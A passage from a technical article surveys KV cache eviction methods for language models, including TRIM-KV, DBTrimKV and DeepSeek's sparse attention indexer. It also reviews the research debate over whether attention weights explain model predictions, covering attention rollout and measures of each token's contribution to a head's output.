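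A second result in favour of eviction comes from LongBench-V2. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 34.1% of the questions correctly using TRIM-KV with a budget of 6,000 tokens, and 28.8% with the full cache. That is 90 and 76 correct answers out of 264. Guessing would get about 66, so the model could barely do the test. In the follow-up, TRIM-KV with a budget of 1,024 tokens got 26.1%, which is below the full cache.

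The advantage over attention-based rules is much better supported. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about chat histories of up to 123,000 tokens, TRIM-KV scored 26.8% and SnapKV 13.8%, both with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The full cache scored 49.4%, however, and TRIM-KV came close, at 44.8%, only with a budget of 32,768 tokens.

### Making scores comparable across heads

TRIM-KV trains its gates with a separate memory limit for each head. A head incurs no penalty below its limit, so a head that needs few tokens can still give high scores to tokens it hardly needs. A $\beta$ of 0.99 may therefore mean different things in different heads.

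The follow-up's method, DBTrimKV, addresses this by sharing the last step of the calculation. For layer $\ell$ and head $h$, the score is

$$\beta_{\ell,h,i}=\sigma\big(w\cdot P_{\ell,h}(x_i)+b\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $\sigma$ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The network $P_{\ell,h}$ differs between heads, but $w$ and $b$ are the same everywhere. A single penalty limits the total for the whole model, and all entries compete for one pool of memory.

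Bui and colleagues tested this on 304 mathematics problems with images, using Qwen3-VL-8B and an average of 256 entries per head. The model solved 51.6% with DBTrimKV and 40.8% with fixed budgets. With a shared pool but no shared final step, it solved 40.1%, so pooling helped only once the scores were on a common scale. With the full cache, it solved 48.7%, nine problems fewer than with DBTrimKV. That difference is too small to show that eviction improves reasoning.

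A map of how DBTrimKV divides the memory shows that most of it goes to a small group of heads, often in the middle layers. As the model reasons about an image, DBTrimKV evicts most of the image's entries, but many heads keep the two markers for the start and end of the image. Bui and colleagues suggest that these markers hold a compressed record of the image. But the start marker comes before the image, so it cannot contain anything about it. Either marker might be acting as an attention sink, and the fact that heads keep the markers isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

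DBTrimKV also ranks tokens by their standing over several future steps instead of one. If $T$ is the last step considered, a token's rank depends on

$$G_i(t)=\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\beta_i^{\,s-i}=\beta_i^{\,t+1-i}\,\frac{1-\beta_i^{\,T-t}}{1-\beta_i}$$

Looking one step ahead gives the same ranking as TRIM-KV. Looking indefinitely far ahead strongly favours tokens that fade slowly: the token with $\beta=0.999$ at age 1,000 gets a value of about 367, while a brand-new token with $\beta=0.9$ gets only 9. Looking two steps ahead worked best at most budgets. Looking five steps ahead raised the benchmark score from 33.9% to 38.5% with 64 entries per head, but lowered it from 52.6% to 46.1% with 1,024. The retention map therefore depends partly on a setting that the researchers choose by hand.

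### Why deleting tokens could help

Eviction could plausibly beat a full cache by reducing what Bui and colleagues call attention dilution, though the evidence that it does is weak. Suppose a head has 10 useful tokens among 10,000 irrelevant ones, whose attention scores are each lower by 2. Each irrelevant token gets only 0.14 times the weight of a useful one, but together they take 99.3% of the head's attention. If eviction removes 99% of the irrelevant tokens and one of the useful ones, the irrelevant tokens' share falls to 60%.

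The result depends on removing irrelevant tokens at a higher rate than useful ones. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that even then, less dilution doesn't guarantee better answers. The removed tokens might have contributed something that the definition of "useful" leaves out, or the head's surplus attention might have been going harmlessly to a sink.

### What a retention score measures

Bui and colleagues propose using retention scores to find out what each head does. The training gives this some support, because the loss rises if lowering a token's $\beta$ changes the model's predictions. The gates therefore learn which kinds of entries matter to the output in each head. Attention weights have no such direct connection to the output.

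But the gate predicts a token's usefulness before any later query exists. If a model processes a contract and then gets a question, each contract token has the same retention score whether the question is about payment or termination. The scores may indicate which kinds of clauses a head tends to keep, but not which clause the model used for its answer.

The formula also means that a token's standing can only fall, and that two tokens can change order at most once. A password that the model needs only after 5,000 steps must therefore have a high standing the whole time. For its standing to be 0.37 at that age, $\beta$ has to be about 0.9998. On the map, this password looks the same as a token that the model uses constantly.

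The follow-up defends the decay with a proof. Suppose that whenever a token is useful, there is a probability of at least $\epsilon$ that it stops being useful within the next $b$ steps. The probability that it stays useful for $n$ steps without a break is then at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^{n/b-1}$$

This corresponds to $\beta=(1-\epsilon)^{1/b}$, or about 0.999 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $b=100$. However, the proof counts a token as useful only until its first lapse. The definition allows some tolerance, so a brief dip in a token's score may not count as a lapse. But the proof does not cover the most dangerous case for eviction, in which a token becomes irrelevant and later matters again.

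Bui and colleagues also measured how long tokens keep receiving attention. In one head of Qwen3-VL-4B, only 13.8% of tokens were among the 256 highest-scoring for any query at least 4,096 positions later. This is good evidence that the head could work without most old tokens, but it doesn't show that their usefulness fades smoothly, because the measure cannot rise with distance. A token that receives no attention for 4,000 steps and is then attended to once counts as in use for the entire period.

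Retention scores depend on how the gates were trained as well as on the model. The follow-up trained two sets of gates for the same frozen Qwen3-4B, one on mathematics and one on general long texts. Their results on AIME24 differ widely at small budgets:

| Tokens per head | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBTrimKV, mathematics gates | 71.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| DBTrimKV, general gates | 36.7 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
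| SnapKV | 1.2 | 15.7 | 41.1 | 62.4 |

The first two rows use the same underlying model, so the gates must have ranked its tokens differently. At least one of the two rankings poorly reflects which tokens the model needs for these problems.

The head-by-head descriptions of TRIM-KV are therefore best treated as hypotheses based on a single example. A head that keeps numbers in one arithmetic problem, for instance, may actually keep whatever the problem is about. Checking the descriptions on more texts is fairly easy, since PyPI's *TrimKV* page offers the code and lists ten sets of trained gates, including some for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

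### A trained scorer that did not beat simple rules

A trained scorer may not learn anything useful. In *On the Limits of Learned Importance Scoring for KV Cache Compression*, Steele (2026) built a scorer with 1.7 million parameters for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It used each token's key, the length of its value vector, its position and the attention it had recently received to predict how much attention the token would get over the next 1, 4, 16 and 64 steps.

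Steele compared the scorer with simpler rules on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the perplexity, where lower is better and the full cache scores 8.42:

| Rule | 10% of tokens kept | 50% of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | 12.31 | 8.91 |
| Random choice | 12.45 | 8.89 |
| First four tokens and the most recent | 11.98 | 8.85 |
| Attention during prefill | 12.15 | 8.82 |

The trained scorer was not significantly better than any of the other rules, including random choice. A version that used only position did slightly better than the full one, at 8.85 with half the tokens kept. Steele also estimated that position provides 0.31 bits of information about future attention, attention during prefill 0.28 and the key only 0.12.

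Steele suggests that the problem may be circular. Future attention depends on future queries, which depend on the text the model writes next, which depends on what the cache kept. A scorer that works without the current query has to average over all these possibilities. TRIM-KV has the same problem but clearly beats simple rules, so this can't be the whole explanation.

TRIM-KV's gates learn to preserve the model's output over thousands of tokens, while Steele's scorer learns to predict attention over at most 64. The gates also take the full vector at each position as input. When Bui and colleagues gave DBTrimKV's gates only keys and values, its score on the image problems with 256 entries per head fell from 51.6% to 43.8%. This suggests that the cached keys and values lack some of the useful information in the full vector.

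Steele's tests may also be too easy to separate good rules from bad ones. With a random half of the tokens removed, the model still found 88.2% of the hidden facts in a retrieval test, compared with 98.0% with a full cache. The random result at 10% is also surprising, because such a selection would usually drop the first token, and dropping it ruined Llama-2-13B's predictions in the sliding-window experiment. The study is a reason not to assume that a trained score must contain more information than position or past attention, but it covers one small model on short texts, and Steele did not test TRIM-KV.

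### Selecting tokens without deleting any

A system can largely avoid the circular problem by waiting for the query before choosing tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that stores every token but lets each query attend to only 2,048 of them, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. A token that the model ignores at one step remains available at the next.

This mechanism, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, first appeared in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same architecture. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each past token $i$ a score for the query at step $t$:

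$$I_{t,i}=\sum_{j=1}^{H^I}w_{t,j}\,\max\big(0,\ q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_i\big)$$

The indexer's queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$ are separate from those of the main attention heads. It has $H^I$ heads, and the weight $w_{t,j}$ determines how much head $j$ counts for the current query. Suppose two indexer heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a token's dot products with their queries are 2 and −5. Negative products count as zero, so the score is $0.7\times2+0.3\times0=1.4$, and the second head's mismatch doesn't cancel the first head's match.

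The main attention heads compute their weights as usual, but only over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. This reduces computation but not memory use. The indexer still scores every past token, but it has few heads and uses low-precision numbers, so this takes much less computation than full attention.

### How the indexer learns to imitate attention

DeepSeek-AI started with a finished model that used full attention. At each position, they added up the attention weights of all heads and rescaled the total to sum to 1. With $H$ heads, this is the average

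$$p_{t,i}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

They then trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens so that a softmax over its scores would match $p_t$, keeping the rest of the model frozen. In a second stage, they turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. They still trained the indexer only to match attention, and the main model only to predict the next token.

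Averaging attention weights over heads does less harm here than on a colour-coded map. The averages sum to 1, so at most 2,048 tokens can have an average of 1/2,048 or more. In a layer with 128 heads, a token reaches this level if a single head gives it a weight of 0.0625. An indexer that selects 2,048 tokens and imitates attention perfectly would therefore always include it. If one head gives a token less weight than this, the indexer could still leave it out and select tokens that many heads attend to weakly.

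The second stage only partly corrects the indexer's mistakes, because its loss compares the indexer with attention only over the tokens the indexer selected. If the indexer leaves out a token that the heads would have attended to, the loss provides no direct signal about that mistake.

Overall performance doesn't seem to have suffered. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its full-attention predecessor on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, and users rated the two similarly. These results compare whole models after much further training, so they don't show how often the indexer misses a relevant token.

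*SeerAttention-R* (2025) keeps the whole cache but attends only to selected blocks of 64 tokens, and it trains only the component that selects them. When the researchers used the true attention weights to select blocks for Qwen3-14B, about 2,000 tokens per step were enough to match full attention on AIME24. With the trained component, it typically took about 4,000. Qwen3-8B solved 74.5% of the problems with full attention. With the trained component, it solved 56.6% using 2,000 tokens, 72.3% using 4,000 and 75.1% using 8,000. Most of the accuracy lost at the smaller token counts probably comes from wrong predictions about where attention would go, rather than from attending to fewer tokens.

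Deleting tokens can work better than keeping them all. In the follow-up's comparison for Qwen3-4B, with 512 tokens per head, DBTrimKV scored 71.2% on AIME24 and *SeerAttention-R* scored 47.0%. One likely reason is that 512 tokens make up only eight blocks, so selecting the block that contains a single useful number uses an eighth of the budget. DBTrimKV can keep scattered tokens, and its gates learn from the model's output rather than from its attention.

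### Reading a map of selections

In DeepSeek-V3.2, the heads in a layer can attend only to the tokens that the indexer selects for that layer at each step. Every other token has an attention weight of exactly zero there, though information from it may still arrive through the cached entries of later tokens or through another layer where the indexer selected it.

A selected token, on the other hand, may have contributed nothing. The indexer selects 2,048 tokens whenever the context is long enough, even if the next word depends on only five of them, and the heads may then give most of the others almost no weight. If the context has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the indexer selects all of them and the map is uniformly dark.

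The indexer is trained to predict attention, so its scores are ambiguous in the same ways as attention. A token may rank highly because it is a sink, because many heads attend to it weakly, or because one head is about to copy it. Distinguishing these cases requires each head's attention weights over the selected tokens. There are only 2,048 of these weights per head at each step, instead of up to 128,000.

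## The dispute over whether attention explains predictions

H2O, SnapKV and DeepSeek's indexer all treat attention weights as a sign of which tokens matter. Researchers have argued about that assumption since 2019, when it was common to explain a model's prediction by highlighting the words with the largest weights. The first tests used much simpler models than today's, but the arguments still apply to attention maps.

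### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden vector $h_i$ at each word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight $\alpha_i$, and a final layer turned the weighted sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, leaving out a constant, this is

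$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_i\alpha_i h_i\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change in a word changes the prediction while attention stays fixed. On film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means attention and gradients ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the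 correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. The BiLSTM, which mixes information from many words into each hidden vector, probably caused the low correlations.

Next, they shuffled the weights at random and searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change a classifier's prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones "was". Both gave a prediction of 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. Such alternatives were easy to find in most datasets. The main exception was hospital records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because those predictions depended on a few telltale words.

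*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a weakness that Neely and colleagues pointed out in the first test in 2021: a low correlation counts against attention only if the other measure is nearly right, and many such measures agree poorly with one another. But in Jain and Wallace's own tests, gradients agreed with the effect of leaving out each word much better than attention did on every dataset but one.

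### Removing what gets the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least show which of the attention layer's inputs matter. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their main model predicted the topic of a question or the rating of a review by combining words into sentences and sentences into a document. Its final attention layer often weighted ten or fewer sentences.

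In 84 to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the most-attended sentence nor removing a random one changed the model's decision. In another 8 to 12%, only removing the most-attended sentence changed it. The largest attention weight thus carried some information about importance, but the model usually made the same decision without that sentence.

An unchanged decision doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence, because other sentences may point to the same answer. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one by one until the decision changed, ordering them either by attention or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention order did.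 Models without such mixing required far fewer removals, and attention order did about as well as gradient order or better.

### The case against the adversarial tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but raised two objections to the adversarial weights. The first is that Jain and Wallace never showed that any trained model would produce those weights. Attention weights are the output of a trained component, but Jain and Wallace overwrote them separately for each text.

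The second objection is that other weights giving the same prediction are bound to exist. The formula above depends on the words only through $\sum_i\alpha_i c_i$, where $c_i=\theta\cdot h_i$ is a single number per word. For an average IMDb review of 179 words, keeping the prediction fixed imposes one equation on the weights and making them sum to 1 imposes another, which leaves 177 degrees of freedom. If the BiLSTM has spread the negative sentiment over many words, their $c_i$ are similar and almost any weights give about the same prediction.

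To see what learned attention contributes, Wiegreffe and Pinter compared it with equal weights. They also used the weights from each trained model to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
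| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Isolated words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Isolated words, their own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Isolated words, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Isolated words, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

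On two news datasets, models with equal attention weights did almost as well as models with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because changing the attention weights proves little when the model hardly needs the attention layer.

The adversary in the last row is a complete model trained to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far from the original's as possible. One such model matched the original's F1 score on IMDb (0.906) even though its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.693. But on most datasets, a given change in attention reduced the accuracy of the imitation more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

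The results with isolated words are weaker evidence that attention explains predictions than they seem. On IMDb, the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's attention weights, but the adversary itself scored 0.905, so the weights worked well in their own model. A recurrent network can carry information from "waste" to the hidden vector at "was" and use it there, while a network that sees only "was" cannot. The test shows that ordinary attention tends to fall on informative words, but not which words a particular model relied on.

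### Plausible, faithful or unique

The two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation is. An explanation that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if the word actually led the model to its prediction. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, and took the fact that very different attention weights could give the same prediction as evidence against faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

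Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that faithfulness doesn't require uniqueness. If either of two switches can turn on a light, the light is on because of the one somebody pressed, even though the other would have worked. But Jain and Wallace's practical warning still holds, because a map with a dark cell at "waste" doesn't show that the prediction would have changed if the model had attended elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter also concluded that the adversarial attention weights they found should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

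Even faithfulness can mean two things. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, mask words at random, with probabilities based on their importance scores, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. In one version, the model recomputes its attention after masking. In the other, attention stays as it was for the full text, so the change comes mainly from the content of the masked words. A word could matter in the second test but not in the first if the model finds the same information elsewhere once the word is gone.

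Huang and Chan also found that earlier tests of this kind were biased because they let methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. When every method kept the same expected number of words, none was consistently best at identifying words sufficient for the prediction.

### What carries over to current models

The figures from 2019 don't apply to today's language models. The models tested then had one or two attention layers and chose between a few classes, while Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and chooses from a large vocabulary. Serrano and Smith warned that checking whether the model's decision changes would be too coarse a test for language models, because almost anything might change the next word. The objection that a model may not need attention at all doesn't apply either, since masking a few dozen retrieval heads can destroy a model's recall.

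The problem of mixed information does carry over to transformers, and it is worse there. A late head attends to entries that dozens of layers have already mixed, so its weights are even weaker evidence of which words in the text mattered.

Two recent studies suggest that average attention is a poor guide to behaviour in language models too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions to avoid a certain word. When the model was under strong pressure to use the word anyway, the share of attention on the word in the instruction was 0.011 if the model used it and 0.012 if it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide differences in a few heads.

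Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to their attention scores in every head of four models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest constant raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%, but predictions did not improve overall in any model. However, they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, and they ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each. The result also doesn't rule out that attention matters in particular heads, because they changed useful and idle heads alike.

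*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), however, offers some evidence that attention can help explain predictions. It scores input tokens by how consistently they receive the maximum attention across layers, and reports that this is about as faithful as more complex methods while using 22% less graphics memory. Attention may therefore be more informative when a method combines several layers than when it relies on one.

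### Attention rollout

The best-known attempt to trace attention back through the layers is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed for models with many layers. Let $W_\ell$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$ and then multiplies the layers together:

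$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{t,i}$ estimates how much of input token $i$ has reached position $t$ after $L$ layers.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the full stop attends only to "waste", and the last position attends only to itself. In the second, the last position attends only to the full stop. The second layer's raw weights for the last position show only the full stop, whereas rollout assigns 0.25 to "waste", 0.25 to the full stop and 0.5 to the last position.

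Attention rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally, that an attention weight equals the share of information passed on, and that averaging over heads loses nothing important. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "propagation" only for what the rollout formula computes, not for how the model's internal vectors change.

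Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. For a larger model that classified sentiment, they used gradients for comparison instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises these tests for comparing rollout only with raw attention and for lacking a measure of relevance independent of the network under study.

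A second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer of the small model, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the text makes it 16 times slower.

In a language model, rollout has a more serious problem. The models in these tests let every position attend in both directions, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that attend only to earlier positions, both methods would favour the first tokens. Attention sinks make this bias extreme. Suppose every later position gives half its attention to the first token in each layer, roughly as in the Qwen team's model without gates. After the averaging with $I$, a quarter of the remaining share moves to the first token at every layer. None of it moves away again, because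 the first token can attend only to itself. Its share after $L$ layers is therefore

$$1-0.75^{L}$$

Rollout would attribute 82% of the prediction after 6 layers, and 99.99% after 32, to a token that often contributes almost nothing.

### An attempt to make the weights unique

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention by trying to remove the ambiguity that adversarial weights exploit. They build on a 2020 result by Brunner and colleagues. A head's output is $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, so it stays the same under any changes $\delta_i$ to the weights that satisfy

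$$\sum_i\delta_i v_i=0,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i=0$$

With value vectors of length 128 and a context of 128,000 tokens, there are at least 127,871 independent ways to change the attention weights while keeping their sum and the attention output the same. Softmax weights are always positive, and small enough changes keep them positive, so infinitely many valid attention patterns give exactly the same output.

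Naim and Asher remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest "efficient attention". It is the unique set of numbers with the smallest sum of squares among all those that sum to 1 and give the same output. They also claim to prove that it never contains negative numbers, which would let it be read as a set of shares, like ordinary attention.

That claim is false. If three tokens have values 1, 0 and −1 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 0.97. The efficient weights are about 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152, which also sum to 1 and give 0.97, but the third is negative. The proof uses induction from the case of two tokens, and it fails at three.

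The example also shows that a unique answer can be misleading. The second token has a value of zero and contributes nothing to the output, yet its weight has risen from 0.01 to 0.333. Efficient attention selects one convenient pattern from all the equivalent ones, and that pattern need not reflect what the model computed.

Naim and Asher's experiments don't resolve the problems with their method. Using the 2019 set-up, with a single attention layer, they found that efficient attention gave nearly the same predictions as the original weights, which follows from its definition. They then replaced each weight $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ and found that predictions changed. This is unsurprising, because for a review of 179 words the new numbers sum to 178 instead of 1 unless rescaled. Their method also identifies only the head's output vector, and many different output vectors can lead to the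 same prediction.

### Where a head looks and why

All of these methods start from the weights and ask what they did to the prediction. None of them shows why the head attended to one token and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. They train a separate network to express the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that researchers can label by the texts that activate them. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, a head's score before softmax then splits into pairs of features:

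$$s_{t,i}\approx\sum_{a,b}x_{t,a}\,x_{i,b}\;f_a^{\top}W_{QK}f_b$$

Here $x_{t,a}$ is the strength of feature $f_a$ at the querying position, $x_{i,b}$ is the strength of $f_b$ at the position it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Bias terms and reconstruction errors make up the remainder. The largest terms show which properties of the two positions matched.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the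 question, as they had expected. An attention map averaged over heads could show equally strong attention to "banana" for both answers.

Another experiment is relevant to the removal tests of 2019. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". It stopped doing so when the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" in about 3 to 10% of heads. When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally". If so, an unchanged prediction after an intervention may only mean that another part of the model has taken over.

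Sometimes the text doesn't show why a head attends to a token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage is about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written a Zambia feature into the residual stream at "a", and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

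Two papers from other groups also trace attention to a small number of components in the queries and keys: *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*.

These methods explain scores better than they explain weights. Weights are relative, so a head may attend to a word mainly because nothing else in the text matched. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. This gets harder as the context grows, because each weight then depends on more scores. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that often attend over long distances.

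## What an attended token contributes to the output

An attention head multiplies each token's attention weight by its value vector, so two tokens with equal weights can contribute very different amounts to the output. One may have a much shorter value vector than the other, or its vector may oppose the other tokens' vectors and partly cancel them. Researchers have proposed several measures that account for these factors. Some measure how much a token adds to the output, while others measure how much the output would change if the token were removed from the cache. The two kinds of measure can rank tokens very differently.

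### Weight, length and direction

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector after the head's output projection. They applied this measure, now called value-weighted attention, to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The markers that separate passages had very large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. Attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for these markers, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they got about as much attention.

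Value-weighted attention does not account for the direction of value vectors. If two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and their values are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each gets a score of 0.5, even though their contributions cancel and the head's output is zero.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how far each token moves the output along the output's own direction. Write $\tilde v_i=W_Ov_i$ for a value vector after the output projection, so that the head's output is $o_t=\sum_i a_{t,i}\tilde v_i$. A token's contribution weight is

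$$c_{t,i}=\frac{o_t\cdot(a_{t,i}\tilde v_i)}{\|o_t\|^2}=a_{t,i}\;\frac{\|\tilde v_i\|}{\|o_t\|}\;\cos(o_t,\tilde v_i)$$

The second form follows because a dot product equals the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. This form splits the contribution into the attention weight, the value's length relative to the output, and its alignment with the output. Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative, but they still sum to 1 because the weighted values add up to $o_t$ and $o_t \cdot o_t = \|o_t\|^2$.

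The formula also works for a whole layer if $o_t$ is the combined output of all its heads. The contributions then sum to 1 over all heads and positions, so a head that adds very little to the output has a small total. Attention weights can't show this because they sum to 1 in every head, even an idle one.

Take the earlier example of four tokens with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and suppose their values are (0.1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) after the output projection. The output is

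$$0.6\,(0.1,0)+0.2\,(2,1)+0.1\,(0,1)+0.1\,(1,0)=(0.56,\,0.30)$$

and its squared length is 0.4036. The first token adds (0.06, 0), which has a dot product of 0.0336 with the output, so it contributes 8% despite getting 60% of the attention. The second token adds (0.4, 0.2), which has a dot product of 0.284, so it contributes 70% with only 20% of the attention. The third and fourth tokens have equal weights and equally long values, yet they contribute 7% and 14%, because the output points more along the first coordinate than the second.

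### The exact effect of deleting a token

Eviction does more than remove a token's contribution, because softmax also redistributes its weight. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, worked out the total effect on a head's output. If token $i$ disappears, its exponential drops out of the softmax sum, and every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$. Leaving out the step $t$, the new output is

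$$o'=\frac{o-a_i\tilde v_i}{1-a_i}$$

Subtracting this from $o$ and simplifying gives

$$o-o'=\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(\tilde v_i-o)$$

The size of the change is therefore $a_i/(1-a_i)$ times the distance between the output and the token's value. The head already has all of these numbers, so it can compute the effect of each possible deletion without running attention again. For the four tokens, the results are:

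| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 8% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.06 |

Deleting the first token changes the output twice as much as deleting the second, although the first contributes far less to it. The first token has a large attention weight but a short value vector, so its main effect is to keep the other weights small. Deleting it multiplies those weights by 2.5 and changes the output from (0.56, 0.30) to (1.25, 0.75). The vector that the head adds to the residual stream more than doubles in length, while its direction changes by less than three degrees. If the first token had 95% of the attention, as sinks often do, deleting it would multiply the other weights by 20. The same kind of growth caused the failure in the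 sliding-window experiment.

Deleting a token with a large contribution can also leave the output unchanged. If a token's value exactly equals the output, its contribution equals its weight, which could be large, but the remaining tokens' values already average to the same vector.

Whether a token looks important therefore depends on what "removing" it means. Setting the first token's value to zero without changing the attention weights would move the output by 0.06, compared with 0.82 for eviction. In *OBCache*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between removing a value and removing a key, and note that removing a key usually does more harm because it changes the whole attention distribution. Their approximate formula for keys sets the key to zero, which leaves the token in the softmax with a score of 0. The third and fourth tokens in the example already have scores of 0,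 so the formula would wrongly predict that losing their keys has no effect.

Goel and colleagues' formula is exact only for one deletion at one step, and the effect of several deletions is not the sum of their separate effects. In the example, deleting both the third and fourth tokens changes the output by 0.05, which is less than deleting either one alone. Their values shift the output in different directions, so the effects of deleting them largely cancel. A system that evicts thousands of tokens by their individual scores ignores such interactions.

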